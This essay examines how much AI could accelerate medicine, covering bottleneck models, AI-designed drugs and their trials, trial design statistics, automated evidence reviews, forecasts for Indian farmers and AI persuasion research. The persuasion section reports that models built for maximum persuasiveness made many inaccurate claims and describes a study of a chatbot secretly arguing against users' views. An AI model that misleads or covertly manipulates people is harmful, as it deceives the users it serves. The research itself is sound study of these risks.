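Medicine is a harder test than mathematics of how much advanced AI could speed up research, because researchers have to give a drug to patients and wait to find out whether it works, while a computer can check a proof within hours. It is also a more important test, since people who expect AI to solve most of humanity's problems usually cite disease first.

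### The case for a tenfold speed-up

The idea of a marginal return to intelligence comes from Dario Amodei, who worked as a biologist before he ran Anthropic. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are no use once the planes run out. He lists five things that can limit progress when intelligence is plentiful:

- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
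- Data: particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity: some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Human constraints: laws, habits and governments are slow to change, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law or harm people to get round them.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

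Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year. Many of these are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as gene sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that if AI made such discoveries ten times as often, most other advances in medicine would follow.

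His evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Successful projects are often small, so money cannot be the main requirement. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on them at the same time.

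The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, an experiment showed in 2007 that bacteria use them against viruses, and the first gene editing came about five years later. A brilliant researcher in 1990 might have guessed what the sequences were for, but would still have needed the experiments. Successful researchers also tend to get better laboratories, which may partly explain why they succeed again.

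Amodei accepts that some delays are unavoidable, and he is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year. But he expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time. For example, it might develop cell cultures that predict a drug's effects well enough to replace animal experiments, or improve how researchers run trials. How much AI speeds up medicine therefore depends on how soon it can get around these limits, and at which steps.

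### A model of research with bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), turns Amodei's question into a mathematical model. (A different economist named Jones calculated how much extinction risk AI might justify.) The model treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. People can do all of these tasks, some of which machines can also do. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much slow tasks hold back the rest.

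The last of these is the bottleneck parameter, θ (theta). If r is the output of each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and speed at one task makes up for slowness at another. As θ falls, the slowest tasks matter more. When θ is −1, the formula describes a project whose steps follow one another, so their times add up. If a project has two steps that each take a year, and AI completes one instantly but can't speed up the other, the project takes one year instead of two. Progress is then twice as fast, and a more intelligent AI could not make it any faster.

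Jones also lets researchers move their budget to wherever it helps most. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, so he assigns the other third to machines. When θ is −1 and researchers divide their money well, each task's share of the spending is also its share of the time. If machines became infinitely good at what they do now, research would take a third less time, making it 1.5 times as fast. Moving the money spent on machines to the human tasks would give those tasks 1.5 times the budget and make them 1.5 times as fast. Together, these gains would make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

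The same reasoning applies to any group of tasks. If the tasks account for a share s of spending and AI makes them free and instant, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s)².

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | Share of present spending | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 1/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
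| The same, and 50% of human tasks | 2/3 | 9 times |
| The same, and 90% of human tasks | 14/15 | 225 times |

The first row may be the most realistic for an AI that only improves on today's machines, because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and equipment such as microscopes. But even a 1.44-fold increase would matter a great deal if it applied to the whole economy. If productivity grows by 1.8 per cent a year, people become about 15 times as rich after 150 years, compared with nearly 50 times as rich at 2.6 per cent.

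However intelligent AI is, it must automate slightly more than half of the tasks humans now do to achieve Amodei's tenfold speed-up. Beyond that point, automating more tasks speeds up progress more than doing the same tasks better. Assuming that machines now do half of all tasks, Jones finds that AI could reach a tenfold speed-up by automating 60 per cent of human tasks with machines 100 times as productive as today's, or 80 per cent with machines ten times as productive.

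Jones and Amodei therefore disagree less than they seem to. They differ on how much of biology AI can do without waiting for people to do physical work or for biological processes. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, controls laboratory robots and tells people what to do next. If it took over 90 per cent of human tasks, Jones's model would allow far more than a tenfold speed-up. But when an AI tells a technician to feed some mice, it has taken over only the planning, not the feeding.

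### How strong the bottlenecks are

The table depends heavily on θ. If θ were −½ instead of −1, machines that were infinitely good at their present tasks would give 3.4 times the progress instead of 2.25. Jones's best evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. However, the study compared research teams made up of different people, and machines may not combine with people in the same way.

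Past improvements in machines also suggest strong bottlenecks. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced millions of times faster. Jones makes a similar point about AlphaFold, which made one important task in drug research vastly quicker without speeding up the whole process much.

His model assumes that money can speed up any task, but no budget can make a one-year trial last six months. If money could not speed up the remaining tasks at all, perfect machines would give 1.5 times the progress instead of 2.25. The figures also describe only the initial gain, and further progress may get harder, as it did for crop breeders. But the model could also understate the gain, because it treats the list of tasks as fixed. An AI that found a way to do without animal experiments would remove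 one of the bottlenecks.

Better health also depends on progress against many diseases at once. Someone saved from a heart attack by a new drug can still get cancer or dementia. Demographers have estimated that ending all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in the United States, because most of the people saved would be old and die of something else.

Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply a similar idea to the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution paper. They divide work into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching even though both require a lot of thought. If the two sectors need each other and physical resources stay fixed, each addition of AI raises output by less, until output hardly rises at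 all. They call this intelligence saturation. In medicine, for example, AI can improve diagnoses and paperwork, but a hospital can still treat only as many people as its staff and operating theatres allow.

The result would be very different if intelligence could easily replace physical work, because output could then keep growing as AI grew. Kording and Marinescu have no direct measurement of how easily it can. They borrow a figure from research on how easily factories replace workers with machines, and they describe some of their other numbers as illustrative. They also point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, but differences between people may be a poor guide to an AI far more intelligent than any of them.

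Medical discoveries have sometimes replaced physical work. Surgeons used to treat severe stomach ulcers by removing part of the stomach, but doctors can now cure most ulcers with antibiotics, because researchers found that a bacterium causes them. This lets a hospital treat more of its other patients with the same number of surgeons. Saturation therefore better describes what AI can do with existing treatments than what it could do by finding new ones.

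### From AlphaFold to a drug for scarred lungs

AlphaFold is the most widely used AI system in biology. It had more than two million users in 190 countries by 2024, according to the committee that awarded its creators a Nobel Prize that year. Drug designers can use it to look up the shape of the protein a drug should attach to, but someone still has to discover which protein to target, make a molecule that reaches it, and check that the molecule does not poison the patient. If finding protein shapes had taken 5 per cent of spending on drug research, then by Jones's formula, making that step free would speed up progress by 11 per cent.

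The drug rentosertib is a better test because AI helped with more of the steps. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, wanted to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs and affects more than three million people. Existing drugs slow the loss of lung function but do not restore it. One of Insilico's AI systems searched biological data and published research for proteins that might drive the disease, and ranked one called TNIK first. Researchers had studied TNIK in cancer but had not tried to treat scarred lungs by blocking it. A second AI system then designed molecules to fit a pocket in the protein.

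Finding the target and choosing a molecule with AI took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, gives the usual time as three to five years. AI may therefore have saved 1.5 to 3.5 years, which is a large share of the early research time but a much smaller share of the whole process, which can take up to 15 years.

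After safety tests in healthy volunteers, the company ran a phase 2a trial, a small first test in patients. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes how 22 Chinese hospitals and clinics randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

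The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. A gain of about 80 millilitres is enough for patients to notice a difference, according to *TechBio 3.0*. Side effects were about equally common in every group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

With so few patients, these averages are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference of 119 millilitres between the groups, with an interval from just below zero to nearly 250. The trial also tested three doses, and the best of three is likely to look good partly by luck.

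Other drugs for this disease have failed at the next stage. Ziritaxestat, designed without this kind of AI, also looked promising in a small 12-week trial. Maher and his colleagues (2023) then tested it in two 52-week trials and found that it did not slow the loss of lung function. Maher is still hopeful about rentosertib and thinks Insilico's method could lead to drugs with a much higher chance of approval.

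Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The previous trial had ended two years earlier. Patients in the new trial will take the drug for 52 weeks (CFi.CN, *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地*, 2026). Even if AI had found the target and designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would have had the drug only about 18 months sooner.

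### The most advanced AI drugs in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion, and the FDA should decide on it by mid-March 2027.

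In June 2026, zasocitinib beat Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). After 16 weeks, 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 per cent of those on Sotyktu, and patients tolerated the two drugs about equally well (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

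Nimbus discovered zasocitinib by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people don't agree on how much AI must contribute to a drug for it to count as a success for AI. People already knew that blocking the protein zasocitinib targets helps psoriasis, so the software contributed a better molecule but no new understanding of the disease.

Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed, including a treatment for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics that got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). AI-discovered drugs have so far done better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but Bilodeau notes that this advantage may not last into later trials.

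Most drugs that pass phase 1 trials fail in a later phase. According to FDA figures reported by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3. The American trade group BIO has put the pass rate at 52 per cent for phase 1 and 58 per cent for phase 3. On either set of figures, more than nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail.

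The table follows 100 drugs at the FDA's rates, using 27.5 per cent for phase 3, and then changes one rate at a time.

| | Start phase 1 | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's rates | 100 | 70 | 23 | 6 |
| 85% pass phase 1 | 100 | 85 | 28 | 8 |
| 66% pass phase 2 | 100 | 70 | 46 | 13 |

Safer molecules would help a little, but doubling the success rate in phase 2, where many drugs turn out not to work, would double the number of new medicines. To achieve this, researchers need to know which proteins cause a disease. AI can suggest likely proteins, but the evidence has to come from tests in cells, animals and people. AI chose the target for rentosertib but not for zasocitinib, so rentosertib's phase 3 trial is a more informative test of AI.

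### Errors, time and patients

Trial designers want to avoid approving useless drugs or rejecting good ones, finish quickly, and expose few patients to risk. These goals conflict, and statisticians can calculate by how much.

Suppose that a drug improves lung function by 0.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much patients vary. If it is 200 millilitres, about two-thirds of patients are within 200 millilitres of the average, and the drug adds 40. An effect this small is easy to miss among the differences between patients. If half the patients get the drug and half a placebo, the number needed in each group is

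n = 2 × (a + b)²/d²

Here d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. The value of a depends on how often researchers will accept a false positive, an apparent effect from a drug that does nothing. It is 1.96 at the usual significance level of 5 per cent. The value of b depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. It is 0.84 for 80 per cent power and 1.64 for 95 per cent. The last column assumes that hospitals can recruit 50 patients a month.

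| Useless drugs that seem to have an effect | Useful drugs missed | Patients in each group | Months to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 390 | 16 |
| 5% | 5% | 650 | 26 |
| 1% | 20% | 580 | 23 |
| 1% | 5% | 890 | 36 |

None of these trials is better than the others on every measure. A company that wants to miss 5 per cent of useful drugs instead of 20 per cent needs 520 more patients in total and ten more months. If the drug works, everyone outside the trial waits ten months longer for it. Someone who is dying of scarred lungs might accept a high risk that a drug is useless, while someone with mild psoriasis has less reason to hurry. Regulators have to choose one trial design for everybody, and patients can reasonably disagree with their choice.

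A stronger drug makes the choice much easier. Because the formula divides by d², doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter. A drug with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations needs about 100 patients in each group for 80 per cent power, and one with an effect of 0.8 needs about 25. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The typical cancer drug, he writes, extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. Drugs with large effects win approval faster, as lenacapavir did. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two might have been enough.

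Better prediction can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs, even if the drug stays the same. Much of the variation in patients' results has nothing to do with the drug, because some patients were already getting worse quickly when they joined and others were stable. If an AI model can predict from scans and blood tests how each patient would do on a placebo, researchers can compare each result with that prediction instead of with the group's average. This leaves less unexplained variation, so the drug's effect is easier to see. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual results, the number of patients needed is multiplied by 1 − r².

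| Correlation between prediction and result | Patients in each group for 80% power | Patients in each group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 650 |
| 0.5 | 290 | 490 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 330 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 120 |

With a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and actual outcomes, a trial can reach 95 per cent power with fewer patients than it used to need for 80 per cent. Better prediction can therefore improve every goal at once, as the quicker vaccine did for the clinic. European regulators accepted a method of this kind in 2022. It is also fairly safe. Researchers still assign patients at random, so if the model predicts badly, the trial loses precision but the comparison between the groups remains fair.

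The need to find rare side effects limits how far trials can shrink. Suppose that a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A trial of 390 people has only a 32 per cent chance of including even one case, and it takes about 3,000 people to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Most trials with about 60 patients in each group would detect a difference as large as the one between zasocitinib and Sotyktu, but Takeda's phase 3 programme included nearly 3,000 people. An AI that could predict side effects from a drug's structure would reduce the need for such large trials, but regulators would first have to see it succeed with many drugs whose side effects they already knew.

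Better prediction does not make patients respond sooner either. Finding out whether a drug still works after a year takes a year, unless a blood test or scan can reliably show the result earlier. In the rentosertib trial, levels of one protein linked to scarring fell most in the patients whose lungs improved most. If larger trials confirm this, doctors might be able to judge similar drugs within weeks. Finding such early signs is an example of what Amodei means by working around a limit. But it takes long trials to show that an early sign is reliable, so the first drugs of each kind would still take a long time to test.

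### More ideas than anyone can test

In Jones's model, the tasks that AI does not speed up soon hold back the rest. If AI helps scientists think of experiments faster than laboratories can run them, untested ideas will pile up. If AI saves a scientist seven hours a week, about a sixth of a normal working week, the scientist can reduce this backlog by spending the time running experiments, but will add to it by thinking of new ones.

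Having more ideas helps a laboratory only if it leads to better choices about which to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and one in ten is right. It makes two discoveries a year, and would still make two if AI gave it ten times as many ideas of the same quality. If AI could select more promising ideas, so that three in ten were right, the laboratory would make six discoveries with the same staff and equipment. To go much beyond that, it would need more people or robots to do the experiments.

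## Getting research results to people who can use them

A drug that has passed every trial helps nobody until doctors hear of it and prescribe it. Other fields have the same gap between a finding and its use, which is why the Chinese fertiliser programme needed nearly 200,000 people to pass on its advice. AI could shorten the delay, because much of it comes from finding, checking and explaining what researchers already know.

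### The 17-year lag

Medical researchers often write that new evidence takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure comes from a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) looked at 135 recent articles that cite the 2000 paper and found that 77 mention the 17 years. It argues that the 2000 paper does not support such a simple statement.

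Balas and Boren got 17 years by adding together other researchers' figures for separate stages. They also made their own estimate by measuring how fast doctors adopted landmark findings in nine areas of medicine. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so it took 15.6 years to reach 50 per cent. The findings took 6.3 of those years to get into reviews and textbooks, and another 9.3 to get into practice. At the same pace, use would reach 25 per cent after about eight years and 100 per cent after 31, so the lag depends heavily on what level of use counts as success.

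Two other estimates also came to 17 years, but they measured different things, as Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) point out in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. One traced citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborn babies. The other measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Of the 23 papers that Morris and colleagues reviewed, only one followed research all the way into practice.

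*So what?*, an article on putting health research to use, describes a newer study with a similar estimate. Five practices in cancer control took an average of 15 years to get from publication to use. Advising patients to quit smoking took 13 years and mammography took 21, perhaps because mammography needs machines and trained staff. The 17-year figure has a weak basis, but delays of more than a decade do seem to be common.

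Shortening the lag between research and its use would be worth a lot. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that the health benefits of British research on heart disease gave a return of 9 per cent a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. The return would have been 13 per cent with a lag of ten years, and only 6 per cent with a lag of 25 years.

However, some delay protects patients, because faster use is only an improvement if somebody has first separated the good findings from the bad. For 25 years, doctors widely gave lidocaine to prevent complications after heart attacks, without any evidence that it worked. Thomson and colleagues mention ivermectin, which some people quickly adopted as a treatment for COVID although nobody had shown that it helped.

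Balas and Boren's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time AI could save by speeding up this sorting. If evidence reached reviews and textbooks instantly, the lag would fall by 40 per cent, from 15.6 years to 9.3. To shorten the rest, AI would have to change what doctors and patients do.

### Reviewing the evidence

Doctors rely on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study of a question, screen out those that do not meet set criteria, extract the data and combine the results. A review takes more than a year on average. Bobrovitz (2025) and his colleagues tested otto-SR, one of the first AI systems to do most of this work, against graduate-level researchers. The revised version of their paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, gives these results.

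| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies correctly kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search finds 10,000 studies, of which 100 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about three of the 100, and the human researchers would miss about 18. Each would also let through around 200 ineligible studies.

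The team then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation known for its strict reviews of health evidence. This took two days, and the team estimated that the same work would have taken one person 12 years. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra studies may have been too new for the original reviews to include. After people checked the disagreements, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result.

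Later tests of other systems have been less encouraging. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could reproduce 86 published reviews. The best search tool found 92 per cent of the studies that the human reviewers had included, but no system listed more than about 51 per cent of them in its final report. Even when GPT-5.4 was given only the correct studies, it listed fewer than half. This may be partly because the model had to write the whole report in one go from titles and abstracts, and some studies are impossible to judge without the full text.

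In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated two reviews of liver disease. For one, an AI model took three hours and $82.50 to screen search results that would have taken a person about 62 hours. It kept 93 per cent of the eligible studies in that review and 86 per cent in the other. But when the researchers had the model draft the reviews, it got sample sizes and effects wrong and sometimes invented findings. They used models hosted by their own university and did not test the most capable ones available.

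Pairing AI with a person may be the best way to use it so far. *Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* reports that researchers with AI help extracted 91 per cent of the data correctly, and those without it 89 per cent. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5 and 2.7 per cent. The help saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which would be about 27 hours for a review of 40 studies.

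AI saves less time the more a reviewer checks its work. *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* (Sung, Altahsh and Garrison, 2026) found that GPT-5 ranked some studies low that Cochrane's reviewers had included, and concluded that people still need to read every abstract. Yet otto-SR missed far fewer studies than the human reviewers it was compared with, so requiring human screening may also reduce accuracy. Reviewers know how often people make mistakes and roughly what kind, but have less experience with AI's mistakes.

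Cochrane's editor-in-chief wrote in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that reviews took longer with the tools Cochrane had tried than by hand, because both the tools and their users needed a lot of training. The editor also warned that private companies make most of the tools and keep their methods secret, so nobody can check whether a tool favours trials that make a particular company's drug look good. Cochrane has since chosen two of 48 tools for a formal test and expected results in late 2026. The test has its own conflict of interest. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of the institutes where he works, has invested in the maker of one of the tools.

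The editor suggests using AI to build shared databases instead of speeding up individual reviews. Today, if one team reviews malaria treatments for children and another reviews them for adults, each screens the same literature separately. If AI collected all the malaria studies once and people checked the result, both teams could start from that database.

### Papers written with AI

Reviewers also have more to read, because AI helps researchers write papers faster. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million papers posted online before peer review, and used signs in the text to identify researchers who had started writing with AI. These researchers then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more on the main sites for biology and social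 science. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because researchers who adopt it may have been about to write more anyway.

The increase was largest for researchers in Asia, many of whom write in English as a second language. Awkward English used to hold back good research, and fixing this does not reduce the quality of anyone else's work.

But editors and readers had also been using good writing as a sign of good research. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal, whereas among papers written with AI, they were less likely to be.

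AI could make it harder for readers to pick out sound papers by how well they are written. Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, half of them sound, and 40 of the sound papers and ten of the weak ones are well written. If the editor reads only the well-written papers, they read 50, and 80 per cent of those are sound. If AI makes all 100 equally well written, the editor has to read all of them, and only half are sound. If AI also increases the number of papers by half, the editor has to read 150, three times as many as before.

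Each author gains by using AI to write up research, whatever the others do, but together they make it harder for readers to find the best work. AI could also do some of the extra reading. Cochrane's editor thinks it is well suited to detecting fraud and keeping track of retracted papers, because both require comparing many studies. Whether readers end up better off depends on whether AI's ability to judge research improves as fast as its ability to write it up.

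### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

AI can also give advice directly to the people who need it. In the summer of 2025, the Indian government sent 38 million farmers AI-based monsoon forecasts by text message. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the forecasts came up to four weeks before the rain. Conventional forecasts of the monsoon's timing usually reach only about five days ahead. Graham and Hoyer (2025) explain in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* that the AI forecasts relied partly on NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines atmospheric physics with machine learning.

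In 2025, the rains reached southern India in early June and then stopped advancing for about three weeks. The AI forecasts predicted the pause, and according to Human Progress' *AI could dramatically improve weather forecasting*, no conventional model did.

A pause like this is dangerous because a farmer has to choose between planting early to make the most of the season and waiting to protect the seedlings from a dry spell. Suppose planting early earns 100 if the rain continues and 20 if it stops, waiting earns 70 either way, and the rain stops in one year out of three. Without a forecast, the farmer does best by always planting early, which earns 73 on average. With a perfect forecast, the farmer plants early in the good years, waits in the bad ones, and earns 90 on average. The forecast moves the farmer's frontier even though the weather, land and seed stay the same.

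Any number of farmers can use the same forecast, and sending it to another million people costs very little. The developers plan to use the forecasting model in 30 countries within two years, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*.

There is less evidence on what farmers did with the forecasts. In a survey, about a quarter reported changing their plans. India's agriculture ministry reported higher figures, 31 to 52 per cent, from telephone surveys in two states. Farmers who kept their plans may have distrusted the forecast or lacked the money to buy different seed, but some will have learned that their plans already suited the weather.

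The effect on income is even less certain. The University of Chicago cites research in which early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, but that research was separate from the 2025 programme, and the effect is several times as large as in the example above, where even a perfect forecast adds only 23 per cent. There is better evidence that forecasts change decisions. Burlig and colleagues' *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana. Farmers who learned that the rain would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who received good news spent more on their crops.

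### Changing minds by conversation

The farmers wanted to know when it would rain, but other people reject what researchers have found. Many psychologists used to think that evidence would do little to change such people's minds. These psychologists thought that people believe in conspiracy theories, for example, because the beliefs meet a psychological need, such as feeling in control.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether talking to an AI model could weaken 2,190 Americans' belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The model then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and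 the effect was just as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Many of these people had apparently never heard good answers to their particular reasons for believing. A friend or teacher rarely knows enough about the melting point of steel to argue with someone who thinks the American government destroyed the World Trade Center, but an AI model can supply the relevant facts. Still, only about a quarter of the believers ended up doubting their theory more than they believed it.

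AI can also persuade people on political questions, where the evidence is usually less one-sided. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 AI models argued about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims per conversation.

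The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible made more than 20 claims per conversation, and nearly a third of them were inaccurate.

This does not prove that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce 20 facts for one side may run out of good ones and start making false claims. If so, better models could ease the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy by finding more facts or checking claims before using them. In Costello's experiment, the model was both persuasive and accurate, but it was arguing for the side that had nearly all the evidence. On a question like how high taxes should be, there may not be 20 strong and true points for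 either side. A campaign that cares only about votes would then have little reason to give up persuasiveness for accuracy.

Models have since become more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

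Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points. This is reassuring about secret manipulation by everyday assistants, though one point could still decide a close election if a company used this method on a whole country.

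### Knowing and wanting

A persuasive AI can be useful to someone who has the facts wrong, but its use is more doubtful when someone has the facts right and wants something else. Mohan Singh, who fought off the smallpox vaccinators with an axe, understood what they were offering but thought that only God should decide who fell ill. An AI that talked him into accepting the vaccine might have protected his neighbours, but unlike one that tells a farmer when it will rain, it would have done so by changing what he valued.

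Some of the people who moved by 21 points may have learned how the policy worked, while others may have given in to a skilful speaker, and the change of opinion alone does not show which. Researchers could better tell the two groups apart by also letting each person hear an equally skilful argument for the other side. People who had learned something important should mostly keep their new view, while those who had only given in should move back. An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine avoids part of the problem because it starts from the participants' own opinions rather than from a conclusion somebody else has chosen.

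Doctors differ in the same way. Some have never heard of a new treatment and need a good summary of the evidence, which AI can provide. Others know about it but have no time to arrange it, or earn more from the old treatment, and they need different working conditions or pay. Working conditions and pay may account for much of the 9.3-year delay between the textbooks and the clinic. If so, better summaries would do little to shorten it.

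### A discovery that its finders withheld

Some research results are also useful to people who would misuse them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they restricted access to the findings.

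According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no "immediate threat to the public". Three days earlier, the American government had published two conflicting notices about the same discoveries that were hard to reconcile, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). One, from three agencies, reported no immediate and widespread threat. The other, from the National Security Agency (NSA) alone, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

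The case for secrecy is that defenders need time. Banks, hospitals and governments have to replace the encryption in millions of devices, while an attacker who learns the method can start at once. Spies can also copy encrypted messages now and read them when they have the means. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the danger in a simple formula. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers need z years to break the old kind, some of the data is at risk whenever

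x + y > z

For example, if medical records must stay secret for ten years and a hospital needs three years to switch, the records are safe only if attackers need at least 13 years. Publishing the method would cut the attackers' time almost to zero. Even announcing that a weakness exists shortens it somewhat, because attackers learn that the search is worthwhile. But an announcement also shortens the switch, because it persuades people to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves had planned to switch several years from now but will do so in the first half of 2027. An announcement makes the data safer if it shortens the switch by more than it shortens the attackers' search.

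Secrecy harms defenders less here than usual because a replacement already exists. The American government has adopted standards to resist future quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, so a hospital can install them without knowing what is wrong with its present system. However, a hospital that cannot afford to replace everything at once would want to know which systems to replace first.

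The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued that week against slowing legitimate research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. Recent events support her argument. Two AI companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third laboratory, perhaps in another country, may soon do the same. Cryptographers also trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. If honest researchers stopped trying, the weaknesses would remain, and criminals might find them first.

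| Choice | What defenders gain | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | Outside experts can check the findings and show which systems are most exposed | Time to switch before attackers have the method |
| Announce the weaknesses but withhold the methods | A reason to switch quickly | Outside checks and advice on what to replace first |
| Stop the research | Fewer new methods of attack that could leak | A warning if someone else finds the same weaknesses |

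Goldwasser's argument also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If others will soon make the same discovery, withholding the methods only gives people some time to switch. The two companies gave no date for publishing the methods. Until they publish them, the public has to trust them and the officials they consult, who have mixed interests. The NSA protects American communications, but it also intercepts foreign ones, so a weakness that nobody else knows about is valuable to it.

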